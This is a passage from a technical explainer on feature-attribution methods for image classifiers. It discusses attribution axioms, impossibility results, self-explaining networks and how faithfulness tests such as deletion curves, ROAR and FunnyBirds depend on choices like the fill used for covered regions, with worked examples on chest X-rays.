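| Sensitivity (b) | if $f$ does not depend on feature $i$, then $\phi_i(f, x) = 0$ |
| Linearity | $\phi_i(af + bg, x) = a\,\phi_i(f, x) + b\,\phi_i(g, x)$ |
| Implementation invariance | if $f(z) = g(z)$ for every input $z$, then $\phi_i(f, x) = \phi_i(g, x)$ |

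Much of this list is older than deep learning. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed that only one way of dividing a joint payoff satisfies efficiency (another name for completeness), linearity, symmetry between interchangeable players, and zero payoff for a player who adds nothing. Lundberg and Lee later stated their own version for models: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Sensitivity (a) and implementation invariance as the two fundamental axioms. They trace completeness to DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backward through a network layer by layer.

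The gradient breaks Sensitivity (a), as when it gave the saturated lung patch a score of zero. Guided Backpropagation also breaks implementation invariance, as a one-feature example shows. Suppose one network computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and another computes $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$. They are the same function, with slope 1 at $x = 1$. But Guided Backpropagation discards the negative slope in the second network and returns 2 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation break this axiom as well. SHAP and SmoothGrad satisfy it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

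Implementation invariance requires the same explanation for any two networks that always give the same outputs, so accepting this axiom means explaining the function a network computes rather than its mechanism. This is probably desirable for a doctor, who can use the two networks interchangeably. A developer may disagree, because if "what the model actually uses" refers to internal steps, two networks that reach the same output through different steps should get different explanations.

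Each axiom is easy to satisfy on its own. A method that gives the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$ to the top left pixel of every image is complete, linear and implementation invariant, but it is useless. It also violates Sensitivity (a), although Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies that axiom. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the implication holds for Integrated Gradients but not for attribution methods in general.

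They also found a more serious error in Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that only path methods, which add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the image, satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance together. The proof came from economics, where it was used to share a project's cost among its participants. In that setting, costs never fall as demand grows, and nobody pays a negative share. Class scores can fall, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

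A path that doubles back can give an input a negative score even when the function never falls as that input rises. For $x_1 x_2$, one such path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, back to $(0,0)$, and then through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Adding up the slopes along this path gives $x_1$ a score of $-1$ and $x_2$ a score of $2$, which sum to 1 as completeness requires. Lundstrom and colleagues restore a version of the uniqueness claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that forbids such negative scores.

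*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that Shapley values are the unique solution satisfying local accuracy, missingness and restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. The result applies only after someone has decided how to represent a missing feature. In an X-ray, that could mean using black pixels, blurred pixels or tissue from another patient, and the axioms don't determine which to use.

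### What a complete map cannot reveal

The axioms guarantee that attributions are assigned consistently, but a doctor wants to know other things, such as whether a slightly denser patch would make the model more or less confident of pneumonia. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022, later published in PNAS) proves that many popular methods can be no better than guessing for this kind of question.

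One feature is enough to see why. Let $x$ be the density of the patch, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the patient's film is 1. Consider the score

$$f_{+}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 0.8 \\ -10(x - 0.8) & 0.8 < x \le 0.9 \\ 10(x - 1) & x > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

and its mirror image $f_{-}(x) = -f_{+}(x)$. Both are 0 at the baseline and 0 at the patient's film. At the film, however, $f_{+}$ is rising with slope $+10$ and $f_{-}$ is falling with slope $-10$. If the patch were denser by 0.05, the first score would go up by 0.5 and the second would go down by 0.5.

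With a single feature, completeness fixes the answer:

$$\phi(f_{+}, 1) = f_{+}(1) - f_{+}(0) = 0, \qquad \phi(f_{-}, 1) = f_{-}(1) - f_{-}(0) = 0$$

Integrated Gradients, SHAP and every other complete method therefore return 0 for both models, while the gradient returns $+10$ and $-10$. The same mismatch can occur when the score is not zero. A model's score can rise from 0 to 5 overall but be falling steeply at the film, so a patch can be bright red on the map even though making it denser would lower the model's confidence.

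Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether the model belongs to a set $A$, say models whose score rises when the patch becomes denser, or to a set $B$, models whose score falls. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to it, including a random one. Let $p_A$ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model in $A$, and $p_B$ the same for $B$. For any complete and linear method,

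$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the map and answers "rises" with probability $p$ achieves $p_A = p$ and $p_B = 1 - p$, which also sum to 1. So a rule that is right 80 per cent of the time for models in $A$ cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 20 per cent of the time for models in $B$.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom above. It requires only that, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature receives the score it would receive if its own function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this means that feature $i$'s score in such a model is exactly $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, so the one-feature example also applies to images with any number of pixels.

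The proof needs two further assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that behaviour near the image doesn't determine behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition because they can produce piecewise linear functions with many bends. Second, the baseline, or enough of the baselines if the method averages over several, must lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about. Otherwise the function has no room to bend between the neighbourhood and the baseline.

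If the doctor wants to know what erasing the letter would do, a complete method can answer the question when its baseline is the same film with the letter erased. The scores then add up to exactly the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two films. But the doctor could get the same number by running the classifier on both films and subtracting.

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, but a developer deploys only one model, which may be better behaved than the contrived $f_{+}$ and $f_{-}$. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets. On the image datasets, every method they tried performed close to guessing, including the gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover. The problem thus isn't confined to contrived functions or to complete methods.

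The theorem does not apply, for example, when the model is known to be linear, because the model class is then too narrow to satisfy the first assumption. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, a complete and linear method returns $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Dividing by $x_i - x'_i$, the feature's difference from the baseline, recovers the weight $w_i$, which fully describes the feature's effect on the output.

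The gradient also answers questions about infinitesimal changes, but those answers are of limited use. A score could rise with slope 10 until the patch is 0.1 per cent denser and then fall sharply. Doctors don't care about a change that small, and the experiments on images suggest that slopes are a poor guide to the effects of larger ones.

The most useful exception is to query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once a user has stated a question precisely, evaluating the model at many nearby inputs can answer it and can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether realistic changes to the patch could flip the diagnosis, and tests 30 random variants of the film. If at least a tenth of all such variants flip it, the chance that none of the 30 does is at most $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. But the auditor must first decide which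 variants count as realistic, a choice that attribution methods leave implicit.

### Faithful in which neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all approximate the model by a linear function $g$ in some neighbourhood of the image. The methods differ in two hidden decisions, namely which neighbourhood to use and how to measure error.

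| Method | Neighbourhood in which it approximates the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small noise added to the image |
| SmoothGrad | larger random noise added to the image |
| Gradient times input | the image, dimmed by a vanishingly small amount |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | every dimmed version between black and the full image |
| Occlusion | features switched one at a time |
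| LIME | random sets of features removed, with more weight on sets close to the original |
| KernelSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values | random sets of features removed, with more weight on very small and very large sets |

Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation don't fit the scheme.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Measure how far $f$ is from the whole class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple functions by the largest error that even the best of them must make:

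$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

where $\ell$ is the error at a point. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

For example, let $x$ be how much brighter than normal a region of lung is, between $-1$ and $1$, and let a classifier's "abnormal" score be $|x|$, since pale patches and dark gaps are both suspicious. The line $g(x) = x$ fits perfectly on films with a pale patch, but at $x = -1$ it predicts $-1$ when the true score is $1$, an error of 2. The best single line for the whole range is flat at 0.5 and is never off by more than 0.5, so by the theorem any line must be off by at least 0.5 somewhere.

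The theorem is limited, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may not matter to anyone, and if the model is itself linear then $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 0$ and there is no conflict. It is still useful in practice because it shows that the question "which method is most faithful?" is incomplete unless it specifies a neighbourhood. For example, the neighbourhood for Integrated Gradients consists mainly of X-rays that are uniformly too dark, and doctors are rarely interested in those.

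Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. If the metal letter always appears next to a particular dark border, a classifier could rely on either and perform equally well in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) all at once. The order of two collinear features is effectively a coin flip. Neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated, so a difference in redness between two adjacent regions may mean little.

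Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, dispute how much even the gradient reveals. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its prediction for one input, and keep only those that would produce the same explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning roughly that its members are less able to fit random labels. Ruling out some functions isn't enough to meet this standard. For example, the gradient rules out $f_{-}$ if the true model is $f_{+}$, but the functions that remain can do anything a short distance from the film. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and that SHAP is uninformative about decision trees.

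Both become informative if the model is known to be simple enough. For gradients, that means limits on the slope and on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit of density, then

$$\left| f(x + \delta) - f(x) - f'(x)\,\delta \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2} K \delta^2$$

With a slope of 10 and $K = 20$, making the patch denser by 0.1 raises the score by 1, give or take 0.1. Without a value for $K$, the slope alone supports no prediction. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer either disclose a property of the model such as $K$ or supply explanations that hold throughout a region around the input. Their theorems cover tabular data, and they leave images to future work. They note, however, that networks trained to be robust against small changes often have more readable gradients, which fits the theory.

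### Must a faithful explanation equal the model?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explanations of this kind for consequential decisions. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a doctor who doesn't know which cases those are can't rely on it for any patient.

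Rudin adds that two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the simpler model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simpler model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.

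This is a strong argument against explanations that are themselves models, such as LIME's linear model, and Rudin defines "explanation" that way. But many saliency maps are not models. "Removing the patch lowers this score by 1" is a measurement, and it can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything about the network. Such a partial statement becomes false only when the reader takes it as a full description of the network or as the answer to a different question.

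Rudin comes close to accepting this, and proposes that researchers call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The remaining objection is that the summaries leave out too much, which is a fair complaint even if every number in the map is correct. A map may show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin also shows nearly identical maps for two different classes, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

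Afroogh and colleagues build on Rudin's argument and describe a paradox in which an explanation detailed enough to be accurate overwhelms its readers, while one simple enough to understand misrepresents the model. That seems right for explanations of an entire network. But for a narrow question, such as whether erasing the letter changes this patient's score, a single number is both accurate and easy to understand. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects on more practical grounds to what it calls "explainability perfectionism". It accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for future research.

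### Models built to explain themselves

Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly. Rudin calls it a myth that such models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1 per cent, and interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing on its own, so designers have mostly tried to make part of the network's computation readable.

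B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, replace the usual weighted sum in each unit with

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^{\top} x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length one. When $B$ is greater than 1, the unit responds strongly only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and the whole network reduces to

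$$S_c(x) = \sum_i W_{ci}(x)\, x_i$$

The map shows the terms of this sum, which add up exactly to the class score. The terms come from the network's own computation, so users don't have to trust a second model. The designers also feed in each colour channel together with its inverse, so a black pixel isn't zero and can receive a score. This removes the blind spot that a black baseline creates for a collapsed lung. The networks were about as accurate as conventional ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2024 Shreyash Arya and colleagues showed that developers can convert a trained network instead of training one from scratch.

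An exact account of how a model computed a score doesn't show what would change that score. $W(x)$ changes with the image, so the sum describes only this film. Both $f_{+}$ and $f_{-}$ can also take the form $w(x)\,x$ with $w(1) = 0$, so the contribution is again 0 for both, even though the two models respond in opposite ways to a denser patch.

Prototype models justify a decision by resemblance. In ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published in 2019, the network compares each cell $z$ of its last feature grid with learned prototypes $p_j$, each tied to a patch of a real training image, and adds up the best matches:

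$$S_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj} \max_z \text{sim}(z, p_j)$$

The result resembles an expert's comparison, such as "this bird's head looks like that bird's head." The final sum is easy to follow, but a deep network computes the features used to measure similarity, and that step is as opaque as before. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image compression a person would hardly notice could change the similarities considerably. The highlighted patch can also mislead, because each grid cell depends on a much larger area of the image than the displayed box covers.

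MedicalPatchNet, the 2025 chest X-ray model, cuts the film into separate patches, classifies each one independently, and averages the results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.907, against 0.908 for a conventional network. An auditor can see exactly how much the patch with the metal letter added to the pneumonia score, and the letter can't affect the scores of other patches. But the model loses context that some diagnoses need, such as the heart's width relative to the chest, which shows whether the heart is enlarged and which no single patch contains. An ordinary deep network still classifies each patch, so the patch's score doesn't show whether slightly denser tissue would raise or lower it.

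## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers test a saliency map by changing either the network or the image and checking whether the map and the class score respond as they should. They use this indirect method because nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare the map with. Some also build artificial tasks that a network can solve only by using a particular feature, so that they know in advance what the map should show.

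### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues require, at a minimum, that a map explaining a network should change when the network changes. Their weight randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones, starting at the layers nearest the output and working towards the image, until the network has lost everything it learned. After each block of layers, the tester recomputes the map for the same image and compares it with the original map. In a variant, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

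In a label randomisation test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design on the shuffled data. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled labels, but the networks performed at chance on new images. If a network trained on chest X-rays with shuffled diagnoses still produced maps that highlighted the same lung patch, the highlighting could not show how the original classifier connects X-rays with diagnoses.

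The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the testers scrambled, both on a large photograph classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person would probably have accepted it.

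These maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data. An edge detector still produces convincing pictures because it traces the outlines of objects. On an X-ray, it would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, which a doctor might mistake for anatomical reasoning.

Adebayo and colleagues show how a saliency map can trace edges even when the network's filter is random and has learned nothing. In their example, the network slides a single 3×3 filter over the image, applies ReLU to each result and adds up the outputs. The map shows the slope of this sum with respect to each pixel, which depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel give a positive value. In an evenly bright area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat, but at an edge the pattern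 changes and the slope changes with it.

Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input passed depended on whether the testers kept the signs of the scores. As the testers scrambled blocks of the network, the correlation with the original map stayed high if they ignored the signs, but fell to zero almost at once if they included them. The outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks had been scrambled. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradients are random.

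### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

When an image contains only a handwritten digit, finding the same saliency map for a trained network and a random one isn't evidence against the attribution method. The trained network's map should highlight the digit, and the map of a random network that responds to anything bright will highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed a digit and sometimes also a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map resembled that of a random network. It did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

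Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how testers compare the maps. A common measure, structural similarity, compares maps $A$ and $B$ in small windows and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get a value of 0.50, while two maps of unrelated noise get 0.005. Low similarity counts as success here, so pure noise gets nearly the best possible mark. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

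Some similarity between the maps from before and after scrambling is also correct. Scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, changing the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both times. In residual networks, skip connections also carry signals around the scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

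The testers also covered image regions with a blurred copy of the image. In this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all of which had beaten it when the testers scrambled the model's weights.

Despite these objections, a method's maps should at least change when the network's behaviour changes completely. If they stay the same, they can't help a doctor distinguish a classifier that uses the lung from one that uses the metal letter. In that sense, passing is necessary. But failing on one task, by one measure of similarity, doesn't prove that a method has this defect, and passing proves very little. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the resulting noise as a map would pass every time.

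### Deletion and insertion

Perturbation tests change the image and keep the network fixed. A deletion curve plots the class score as the tester covers regions of the image one at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and reruns the classifier after each step until the whole image is covered. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with a fully covered image and uncovers the regions in the same order. The score should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

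In an invented example, a classifier gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9, and the tester divides it into quarters. Map A ranks the quarter with a pale patch first. Map B ranks the quarters in the opposite order.

| Map and fill | Start | 1 covered | 2 covered | 3 covered | All covered | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, black | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B, black | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
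| A, white | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| B, white | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

To get the area, join the points with straight lines. For map A with black fill,

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

Map A does much better with black fill, but map B does better with white fill, even though the classifier, the film and both maps are unchanged. Dense tissue is pale on an X-ray, so a white square over the pale patch may still look like disease, and the score drops only to 0.7. White squares over clear lung may look like fluid, which takes probability away from pneumonia.

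Insertion doesn't settle which map is better, because its result also changes with the fill color. Uncovering the first quarter on map A's list gives the same image as covering the first three on map B's, so A's insertion curve is B's deletion curve read backwards. A has the higher, and so better, insertion area with black fill (0.575 against 0.30 for B), but B does with white fill (0.525 against 0.40 for A).

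Some researchers delete regions in both orders, least important first and most important first, and subtract the second area from the first. For map A this gives 0.275 with black fill and −0.125 with white. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses this difference to evaluate BiCAM, a new method for vision transformers, setting the image's 196 patches to zero one at a time. BiCAM had the best difference on ImageNet, 0.382 against 0.369 for an existing method, AGCAM. AGCAM was slightly better on the deletion curve alone, with an area of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165.

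### Why the fill changes the result

The usual explanation is that covered images are unlike the training data. A classifier trained on complete X-rays has not been trained on images with a black square. When the score drops, the cause may be the missing tissue or the square itself.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of fill affects the deletion test. They ran the test for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using fills such as noise, a single colour, and shuffled pixels from the same area. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill, so a researcher could often choose a fill that favoured a preferred method.

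They also showed that unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation. A linear model applies the same weights to ordinary and strange inputs, yet the best map for it still depends on the fill. Suppose a model has weights 3 and 1, and an image has feature values 1 and 5. Setting each feature to zero in turn changes the score by 3 and 5, so the second feature matters more. Adding the same amount of noise $\xi$ to each in turn changes the score by $3\xi$ and $\xi$, so the first matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal for a linear model with zero fill, while the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal with uniform noise. The results disagree because erasing a feature and disturbing it are different operations, not because the test is in error.

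In the ImageNet experiments, rankings by insertion were much more stable, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image that is only fill, and 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from steps at which the image is still far from the training data. Maps that quickly make the image look normal therefore do well. Picard and colleagues found that none of the common fills they examined both removed the information and kept the image close to normal. They propose generating a fill for each network by searching for an image that leaves its second-to-last layer inactive, and report that this improves the trade-off.

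### Retraining, repainting and adversarial pixels

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2018. The tester covers the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the covered images, and measures how much accuracy is lost. Because the new network has trained on covered images, it is already familiar with covered pixels when it is tested. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen note in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) that several attribution methods did about as badly as a random ranking in this test.

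ROAR tests maps on a retrained network rather than the one they explain. If every pneumonia film has both a pale patch and a metal letter, the original classifier might use only the patch. When ROAR covers the patch in every film, the retrained network can learn the letter instead and be just as accurate. A map that correctly highlighted the patch would then look worthless. ROAR also needs a new training run for every attribution method and every proportion of the image covered.

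The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map marks the exact outline of an enlarged heart, a network can recognise that outline after the heart is removed. ROAD, which Yao Rong and colleagues published in 2022, makes the outline harder to see by filling each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It doesn't retrain the network. The fill may also restore what the tester meant to remove, since a few removed pixels inside a pale patch are filled in from pale neighbours.

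In a vision transformer, the tester can avoid choosing a fill by using attention masking. The other tokens then can't attend to a removed patch, so the patch is left out of the computation. This works only for transformers, and a network trained on complete images may still behave oddly when many patches are missing.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, fill the removed region with adversarial pixels, meaning pixels altered specifically to make the network fail. Starting from the original image, the tester takes ten steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, keeping every change within a set range. The range is just wide enough that replacing the whole image brings accuracy down to about chance. The tester then copies the altered pixels into the highest-ranked part of the original image and measures accuracy, and does the same for the lowest-ranked part. The score is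 the average gap between the two results:

$$\text{ABC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{Acc}_k^{\text{low}} - \text{Acc}_k^{\text{high}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{all replaced}}}$$

Here $\text{Acc}_k^{\text{high}}$ is the accuracy after replacing the $k$-th share of highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 5 or 10 per cent, and $\text{Acc}_k^{\text{low}}$ is the accuracy after replacing the same share of lowest-ranked pixels.

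Testers can also use the formula to check the test itself. A random map has no real order, so its gap should be zero on average, and any other value must come from the way the tester replaces pixels. Across images, sound recordings and brain signals, random maps generally had a gap closer to zero with AIM than with zero fill or neighbour averaging. AIM also ranked methods most consistently between the two orders of removal in 30 of 48 set-ups, but on images it led neighbour averaging by only 5 set-ups to 4.

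The fill again affected which method ranked first. On images, AIM ranked a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM first, while both alternatives put Grad-CAM itself first. One possible objection is that adversarial pixels reveal where a network is easy to fool, which may differ from where it normally finds its evidence. AIM ranked the plain gradient last on images, which is evidence against another possible problem, that the test might favour gradient maps because its adversarial pixels come from gradients.

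### A test on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues show how much the choice of fill can matter. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and compared attribution methods on 116 test scans. They removed patches in steps of 5 per cent, with four kinds of fill. The "black" and "white" fills were values outside the range of any test scan. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and for a random order, and lower is better.

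| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout adds class gradients to attention rollout. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. With black fill, Grad-CAM is barely better than random, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (0.338 to 0.356 and 0.348 to 0.363). With attention masking, Grad-CAM is much better than random.

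Most of the difference comes from the random row. Grad-CAM's area hardly varies across the columns, while the random order's area rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Black squares apparently ruin the prediction wherever they fall, so it matters little where a map places them. A hospital that tested only with black fill might conclude that Grad-CAM was useless for this model, and HiResCAM would look slightly worse than chance.

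Comparing class-specific with class-agnostic maps needs similar care, because only the class-specific method is given the class to explain. With attention masking, the class-specific Grad-CAM had an area of 0.336, much better than the 0.413 of ordinary attention rollout, which is class-agnostic. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to remove this advantage, its area rose to 0.475, worse than rollout's. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from being given the class.

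The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. This doesn't invalidate the test, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate classifier.

### Tasks with a known answer

Planting a feature in an image avoids the need for a fill. Yona and Greenfeld, for example, added shapes to images, and a network that names the shape with 99 per cent accuracy must be using it. They also placed pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. The maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for untrained networks covered both pictures. However, the trained network was right on only 77 per cent of new pairs, so the correct map for any single image is less certain.

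Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, build on a similar idea that needs no special training. They arrange four photographs in a square mosaic, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and calculate what share of the map's positive scores falls on the two from the class being explained. A map that spread its positive scores evenly would get 50 per cent. The test assumes that evidence for a class appears only in pictures of that class, which is plausible for a sports car and a tabby cat but less so for two similar breeds of dog. Fresz and colleagues use mosaics of both similar and dissimilar classes.

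Developers could also use a planted feature to estimate the two probabilities a doctor needs to interpret a map that highlights the lung. A developer could stamp a metal letter on X-rays so that only the letter predicts the label, then train a classifier on them. The share of films on which the attribution method still highlights the lung estimates $b$, the chance of a falsely reassuring map. The same share for a classifier trained on films without letters would estimate $a$, the chance of a correctly reassuring map. These estimates apply to the hospital's own classifier only if the method reveals real shortcuts about as easily as the planted one.

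In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created an artificial world for such tests. They designed beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings that can be combined in 2,592 ways, and picked 50 of these combinations as species. To remove a beak, they redraw the bird without one. The training set includes birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that would fit what remains, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

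One test removes each part of the pictured object in turn, records how far the class score drops, and compares the order of the drops with the order of importance on the map. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two orders, the map's score for one image is $(1 + \rho)/2$. Suppose the parts, ordered from largest drop to smallest, are beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and a map swaps the beak and the wings. Then $\rho = 0.9$ and the map scores 0.95. A map unrelated to the network would average 0.5.

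All 24 combinations of network and method that Hesse and colleagues examined did poorly on this measure. The maps tended to highlight the parts that mattered but did not reliably show how much each one mattered. This is a problem for anyone who reads deep red as "more important" than pale red. The benchmark also revealed a problem with the prototype network ProtoPNet. Of 1,000 patches it picked out in test images, only 510 showed a bird part that also appeared in the matching prototype, and about a quarter contained no bird part at all.

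The known answers have limits too. Hesse and colleagues measure each part's importance by removing it alone, and they acknowledge that this treats the network as if it processed the parts separately. If either the lung patch or the letter is enough for a classifier, removing one at a time would give both an importance of zero. Cartoon birds are also much simpler than X-rays. It is therefore sensible to combine the benchmark with tests on real photographs. *ConEx* (2026) does this by reporting FunnyBirds results alongside insertion and deletion.

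### When the tests disagree

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on evaluating explanations automatically and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They found no standard procedure, so a developer can report whichever results look best, even without intending to mislead.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested how often the choice matters. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 measures to 17 attribution methods on images and 3D data. For images, the transformer method of Chefer and colleagues ranked first of 17 on ROAD and last on sufficiency. ROAD, described above, measures what happens when the tester removes the highlighted regions. Sufficiency in this benchmark measures whether images with similar maps receive the same prediction. Although both count as measures of faithfulness, a method could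 easily do well on one and badly on the other.

For four of the methods, including gradient times input, measures of the same quality agreed with each other significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27 per cent of image set-ups. Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting how much they disagree, because an average hides the disagreement. They suggest starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines. On images it ranked first on insertion but only eleventh on sufficiency, so its suitability depends on what a user cares about.

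It is also unclear how far a ranking carries over to another network. Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly held across network designs, except for the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation. But *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) concluded that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably apply to vision transformers. The order of methods also changed with the network on FunnyBirds. The safest course is to repeat the test on the network in question.

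A map can score well without using any information from the network. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, used a measure that crops the photograph to the highlighted region and enlarges the crop. A map scores well if the region is small and the classifier still recognises the object. A fixed box in the centre of every photograph was very poor at locating objects, but it beat most of their trained methods on this measure, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

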